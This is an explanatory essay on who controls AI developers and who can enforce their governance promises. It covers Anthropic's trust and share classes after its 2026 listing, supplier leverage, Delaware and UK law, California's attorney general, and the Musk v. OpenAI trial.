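Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else will hold the Class T share. According to the filing quoted in KSL, the company wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder did not share it. This protection is weak because the new holder would choose most of the people who interpret the purpose.

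### Advice on a release, but no veto

Four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, the Wall Street Journal described the trust as able to block important decisions. Bilanz carried the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The S-1 gives the trust a more limited role, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees can advise and choose directors, but they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

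Kahn writes that trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. If the trustees advised against releasing a model, the company could release it anyway. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board to stop a release. They could ask the directors they elected to vote against it, but those directors owe their duties to the company and might disagree. The trustees could then replace them. All this would take time, and a company can release a model in a day, so the threat of replacing directors is more useful against a pattern of carelessness than against a single release.

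The board's safety and risk committee is closer to the decisions than the trust is. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, both elected by the trust. Choosing these directors may be the trust's most practical influence on safety, though that depends on what the committee is allowed to stop and how well two part-time directors can assess a new model.

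Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain events. Under the pre-listing charter, loops notes, these included a transfer of a majority of the shares and a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If Anthropic planned to hand such a model over to Amazon, for example, the trustees would know beforehand and could try to dissuade the board. DeepMind's health panel had no known right to such notice when Google took over the unit it was reviewing. But this right does not let the trustees block a transfer, and it is useful only if they can act before the transfer happens.

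### What Amazon and Google can still do

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 per cent. At the offer price of $83 a share, the two stakes together were worth roughly $400 billion. Both companies hold Class N shares, so neither can vote for a director. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry votes, but the buyer would only share in the 49.9 per cent.

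Suppliers kept buying shares on these terms at the time of the listing, when Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N shares.

Investors such as Google get more influence from their contracts with Anthropic than from their shares. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google has since paid some of that money, and $10 billion was still to come after the listing. If the trust's directors persuaded the board to hold back a new model for three months, Anthropic would lose sales. If its revenue then missed a target, it might also lose access to some of Google's money, even if Google made no threats. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much a delay would cost.

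Broadcom has a different kind of influence because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for its chips. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". These rates give Anthropic's board a strong reason to keep revenue growing.

Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic is also in a better position than OpenAI was in 2023, when Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, because it buys from several competing companies. If one became difficult, another might offer more chips. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months from the end of September. It could pay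 those bills without further help from suppliers. After that it would depend on sales and new financing, and even with enough cash it could not replace a data centre quickly.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. In its S-1, Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, including the election of directors.

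Founders with extra votes are common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic is unusual in that even its founders do not elect most of the board.

The public learned much more about the trust because of the listing. In early October, loops complained that the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were secret. By the end of the month, Anthropic had filed the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders as exhibits. DeepMind never sold shares to the public, so no such filing revealed its review agreement.

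A listing also brings new pressure because it gives employees' shares a daily market price. Employees had shares before the listing, but it was harder to see from day to day how much money caution cost them. If news of a delayed model cut the share price by a tenth, an employee with $5 million of shares would lose $500,000. The same employee might soon be voting on whether the trust could remove a director who opposed the delay.

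Anthropic has tried to limit shareholder pressure in the long run. When the founders' special share disappears, the board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. Shareholders will then need more than one annual election to replace all the directors they elect.

### An untested majority

The best evidence for Anthropic's approach is that investors accepted it. They put more than $100 billion into the company in November alone, knowing that trustees and founders would choose the whole board. Google had refused DeepMind's founders a much weaker arrangement, and OpenAI had to renegotiate its structure repeatedly to raise money. Anthropic's results gave it more bargaining power than DeepMind or OpenAI had, so a laboratory with less revenue might not get the same terms.

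However, the trust is only part of the reason investors have so little power. Class N shares keep Amazon and Google out of every ordinary vote, and the Class F share would let the founders outvote everyone else even if the trust did not exist, so the trust adds little protection against investors while the founders are in charge. It matters mainly as a check on the founders, but the fourth seat makes it weakest in that role.

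Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, similarly argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they like, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, but good governance has some value for safety. Experienced outsiders may notice that executives are hiding bad news or rushing a decision, even if they cannot evaluate a model themselves.

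Nobody has reported a case in which the trust removed a director or forced the founders to change course. The trust may have influenced them privately, and its right to replace directors would make its advice harder to ignore. The founders may also have agreed with the trustees so far. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, for instance, its leaders appear to have wanted to refuse, so the episode is little evidence of what the trust could do if they wanted to drop the limits.

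Trustees have a place to disagree in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish a report every year. Trustees could write a critical commentary without a vote of the board or the employees, which would be awkward for a listed company.

The trust will become more important when most of the founders have left. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, with no founders' share to settle the general vote. Class A shareholders would hold all the general votes, so if the rule for overriding the trust counts votes in the ordinary way, outside investors could for the first time reach the required majority by themselves.

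## Who can enforce the arrangements: courts, attorneys general and public disclosure

If Anthropic refused to seat a director whom its trustees had validly elected, the trustees could ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to rule on who holds the seat. They would probably win, because the company's charter gives them, through their share, the right to fill it. If Google broke its reported 2014 promise about DeepMind's AGI, perhaps nobody outside the group could sue.

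Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim, and someone without it loses even when a company has clearly broken a commitment. A person with standing also needs a useful remedy. For an ethics board that has lost its veto, this would be an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

| Arrangement | Who could probably sue | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|
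| DeepMind's review agreement | DeepMind or Google; perhaps the founders or board members, depending on the secret terms | Google to stop using or moving the technology without consent |
| A 3-3-3 board for DeepMind (never adopted) | An outsider whom Alphabet had promised not to dismiss the directors | Alphabet to keep its promise |
| OpenAI's nonprofit purpose | The nonprofit's current directors, the attorneys general and perhaps donors | A halt to a transfer, or the return of charitable assets |
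| OpenAI's 2025 promises to California | California's attorney general | OpenAI to keep them |
| The AGI clause | OpenAI or Microsoft | A ruling on what the licence covered, or damages |
| A public benefit corporation's duty to balance | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A halt to the decision |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees, over the election of directors | Anthropic to recognise the director |

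### Contracts and people who did not sign them

English law traditionally allowed only the parties to a contract to enforce it, but the UK's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* relaxed that rule. The Act may apply to DeepMind's review agreement because DeepMind is a London company, though the parties could have chosen California law instead.

Someone who is not a party to a contract can enforce a term if the contract says they may. They can also enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend them to enforce it. The contract has to identify them by name, by description or as members of a class, but they need not exist when the parties sign it. A right can therefore belong to whoever sits on an ethics board twenty years later. Outsiders who qualify can get any remedy available to a party, including an injunction.

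The Act could have protected the ethics panel at Lantern, the invented laboratory whose parent, Harbour, deleted the panel's veto. If the contract had let the panel's members enforce the veto, and they had written to Harbour to accept that right, Harbour and Lantern could not have deleted the veto without the members' consent, even though Harbour controlled Lantern.

Harbour's lawyers could easily avoid this. Many commercial contracts exclude the Act, and the Act lets the parties include a term allowing them to amend the contract without anyone else's consent. If Harbour chose the panel's members, it could also wait for vacancies and appoint people who would agree to the change.

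The Act gives outsiders no rights under a company's articles of association, so an ethics panel that wants to be able to sue is better off with a contract. The general public would probably have no right to enforce either. If two companies promised that AGI would benefit humanity, a judge would be very unlikely to conclude that they meant to give everyone the right to sue them.

DeepMind's founders are the people most likely to have such rights, because they reportedly sat on the ethics board and had insisted on the ban on military use. English law normally allows six years to sue for breach of contract. If the ban is still binding and the founders can enforce it, they have until 2032 to challenge Google's Pentagon contract of April 2026, though there is no sign that any of them intends to.

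### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit and public benefit. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty. Without these limits, anyone could sue a company whose purpose is to make AI go well for humanity, claiming to be a beneficiary.

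The minimum stake is 2 per cent of the shares, which several shareholders can reach together. For a listed company worth more than $100 million, the minimum is instead $2 million worth of shares.

At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a shareholder would need 24,097 shares to meet the $2 million threshold for a listed company. If Anthropic were unlisted, the threshold would be 2 per cent of the company. The reported value of Amazon's and Google's stakes implies that the whole company was worth about $1.4 trillion, which would put 2 per cent at roughly $29 billion, so listing lowered the threshold about 14,000-fold. OpenAI Group is still private, and 2 per cent of it is about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft can each meet that threshold alone, but most employees and funds cannot. If OpenAI lists, its threshold will also fall to $2 million.

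Anthropic's trust probably cannot meet the threshold by itself, because its single share carries no financial stake. It would have to join other shareholders or rely on its power to replace directors.

Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019), an earlier version of the rule, covered only suits shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The current version covers every kind of action, so a small shareholder cannot avoid the threshold by suing in their own name. In a derivative suit, the shareholder must normally also have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. Someone alarmed by the release of a dangerous model therefore could not normally buy $2 million of shares the next day and bring a derivative suit over the release.

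A shareholder who met these conditions would still probably lose, because courts accept almost any informed and disinterested decision. Even a director with a fortune in company stock can count as disinterested, because owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Shareholders can also sue directors for giving up too much profit, and they have more reason to bring that kind of suit. At OpenAI, such a claim would be especially weak on safety questions, where the directors must ignore profit.

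The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors could break the trust agreement. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that the company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Enforcement is therefore left largely to the managers and investors whom the trust is meant to restrain.

### What the attorneys general can do

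A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves usually cannot sue to enforce its obligations, so a state official does so for them. According to the California Department of Justice memorandum with OpenAI, the state's attorney general is responsible for making charities follow their founding documents and for protecting their assets. This responsibility extends to charities from other states that operate or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so it answers to both states.

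An attorney general can investigate a charity, ask a court to stop a transfer of its assets and try to recover what it has already given away. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a case, much longer than most private claimants have.

The 2025 memorandum makes these powers easier to use. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation weakens its control, and the 21 days do not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. A state court in San Francisco decides disputes between the two sides over the memorandum. Attorney General Rob Bonta also conditioned his approval of the restructuring on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, which gives the state grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI misled it.

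Even so, 21 days is very little time to examine a change of control at a company worth close to a trillion dollars. Delaware's review of the recapitalisation took more than a year. California would probably have to ask a judge for a temporary injunction before finishing its investigation.

Neither state has sued OpenAI. Their main achievement was persuading it to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the possibility of a lawsuit must have helped. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics still thought California had settled for too little.

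The main weakness of this system is that nobody can make the attorney general act. Elon Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his lawsuit against OpenAI as a plaintiff and to authorise Musk to sue on the state's behalf. Bonta had answered neither request when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

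Attorneys general are also elected, and their states want the companies they supervise to stay. OpenAI's first numbered promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, and the introduction mentions the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue the company brings. I found no evidence that this made Bonta lenient, but a future attorney general would have to weigh those jobs before suing, and might reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would leave.

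### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk is the only person known to have taken a dispute over one of these arrangements to trial. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in early 2024, and one of his claims relied on the AGI clause. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4, released a year earlier, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

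Musk's claim had little chance of success. GPT-4 could not outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the contract left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had reached AGI. Musk was not a party to the licence, and OpenAI and Microsoft were both content for Microsoft to keep selling GPT-4. He withdrew the case in June 2024, before any judge ruled on the claim.

Musk sued again in federal court that August, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts. The case grew to 26 claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others. His main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would mean that OpenAI could use the money only for a specific purpose. He said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

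In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's conversion while Musk's lawsuit continued. Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails. In one, Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The judge called it a "toss-up" whether such emails had created a trust. She wrote that if they had, stopping the conversion would be in the public interest, because using taxpayer-subsidised donations to fund a for-profit causes irreparable harm. But three weeks earlier Musk had offered to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion, which she thought undermined his argument about harm.

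She also ruled that Musk could not sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors. California gives the right to bring such a claim to the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorises, the charity itself, and its current members, directors and officers. Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis had left OpenAI's board, so they did not qualify. On this reading, the directors who lost their seats after dismissing Altman in 2023 also lost that right, although they knew more than almost anyone about how OpenAI's leaders behaved.

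Musk did better in January 2026, when the judge ruled that a donor can enforce a charitable trust. In the ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, she traced how California had loosened its rule that only the attorney general could sue. In 1964 the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in a trust. In 2005 an appeals court let a foundation sue the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for not properly filling a professorship the foundation had paid for.

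OpenAI argued that Musk had also given up any claim by donating through intermediaries. He had put much of the money into donor-advised funds, whose managers legally own the donations but take donors' advice about which charities should receive them. The judge replied that a large share of charitable trusts would go unenforced if donors lost standing to sue by giving this way.

The judge left a trial to decide whether Musk had attached any conditions to his gifts. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can, such as one to a hospital for medical research. There was evidence on both sides. Altman and Brockman had repeatedly assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, but its 2016 application for tax exemption did not mention any agreement with him. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according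 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

At the three-week trial, Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. By the end, his remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Since Musk sued in August 2024, the trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021.

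OpenAI had good evidence that Musk did. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit partnership in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither message. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have discovered the full extent before 2023. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told him the size of the profit cap, or told him that OpenAI had moved almost all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

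On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they deliberated for less than two hours. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claims against Microsoft.

Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. No ruling on an appeal was known by early December.

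### What the verdict means for founding promises

The verdict settled very little about whether a nonprofit's founders must keep their early promises. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's emails had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Other judges may follow or reject the ruling that donors have standing, because it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law.

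The finding on timing seems fair to Musk, who was rich, well advised and unusually well informed. It would be harsher on an ordinary donor when a charity changes slowly. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything. A jury later found that his time to sue had already run out by December 2024, when OpenAI proposed to end that control. A charity's leaders could exploit this by converting it in small steps, each too minor to justify a lawsuit. But OpenAI's investors had put in billions of dollars based on its published structure, and a time limit protects them from a donor who waits to see whether the company succeeds.

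Founders who want their promises to last should put them in a signed gift agreement that states the consequence of breaking them. The foundation that paid for the UCLA professorship required the money to go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions. An AI charity's first donors could similarly require the charity to transfer its intellectual property to a second charity if it ever gave up control of its technology. The second charity would then have a clear right to sue and a financial incentive worth billions of dollars. No AI developer is known to have such a term.

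Musk's case also raises doubts about relying on private plaintiffs. Few people can afford a lawsuit on this scale, and those who can often have a personal interest in the outcome. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and Altman accused him of using the case to hinder OpenAI. An attorney general has fewer such conflicts of interest but has many other cases to pursue.

### How outsiders learned the terms

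The lawsuit failed to change OpenAI, but it made internal records public. Each side in a US civil case can demand documents from the other, and many of these become public exhibits. Besides the 2019 contract with Microsoft and the profit caps, the exhibits include a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that others could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Another document shows that in February 2022 Altman told Microsoft about plans to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", which OpenAI did not propose publicly until almost three years later.

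The exhibits also describe the early agreements more precisely than press reports do. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft got an exclusive licence to sell just one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

Lawsuits make documents public only if someone has standing and the case survives long enough. Even then, companies withhold some material. OpenAI (2025) redacted the public version of its request for judgment without a trial. After extracts from Brockman's private journal appeared in Musk's case, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright requested the journal too. OpenAI opposed the request as a "severe invasion of privacy", according to Law360.

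Other terms became public because a law required it. Anthropic filed its trust agreement when it sold shares to the public, and state records showed that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation. California published its full memorandum with OpenAI. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report only every two years, and only to shareholders, but OpenAI promised California a public report every year.

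No lawsuit or legal requirement of this kind has brought out DeepMind's review agreement.

### How secrecy weakens enforcement

People cannot enforce a term they don't know about. Secrecy also undermines the protection in the UK's 1999 Act, because the parties can freely amend a term until an outsider has accepted it or relied on it. If an ethics board is secret, its members could accept or rely on a term, but the public could not.

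Leaks are more useful to journalists than to plaintiffs. In late 2024 xAI joined Musk's lawsuit and accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund competitors. As evidence, it offered articles from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, which Judge Gonzalez Rogers called hearsay and gave little weight. Anyone trying to enforce DeepMind's review agreement in her court with only a magazine article would have the same problem.

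A partial announcement can make a claimant's position worse. Musk complained that OpenAI's public statements about its for-profit arm were "bare bones", but the time limit for suing may start once a donor has seen even a vague announcement. If the important details are secret, the donor has to choose between suing on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late.

Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality. In a sworn statement in the dispute with xAI, Altman said that some investors received confidential information from OpenAI and would lose access to it if they took an active stake in a competitor. He called this standard practice and necessary to prevent misuse. DeepMind's experience with the guests at its SpaceX meeting supports his argument. Publishing prices and revenue targets would also show a company's next partner what terms to ask for.

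These reasons apply much more to research plans and commercial terms than to rules about who appoints a board, who can change its powers and who can sue. California's memorandum with OpenAI covers many such rules in six pages, and OpenAI raised $122 billion five months after signing it. OpenAI could probably also publish the contract that gives the safety committee its veto, with any technical details removed, without losing investors or helping a competitor.
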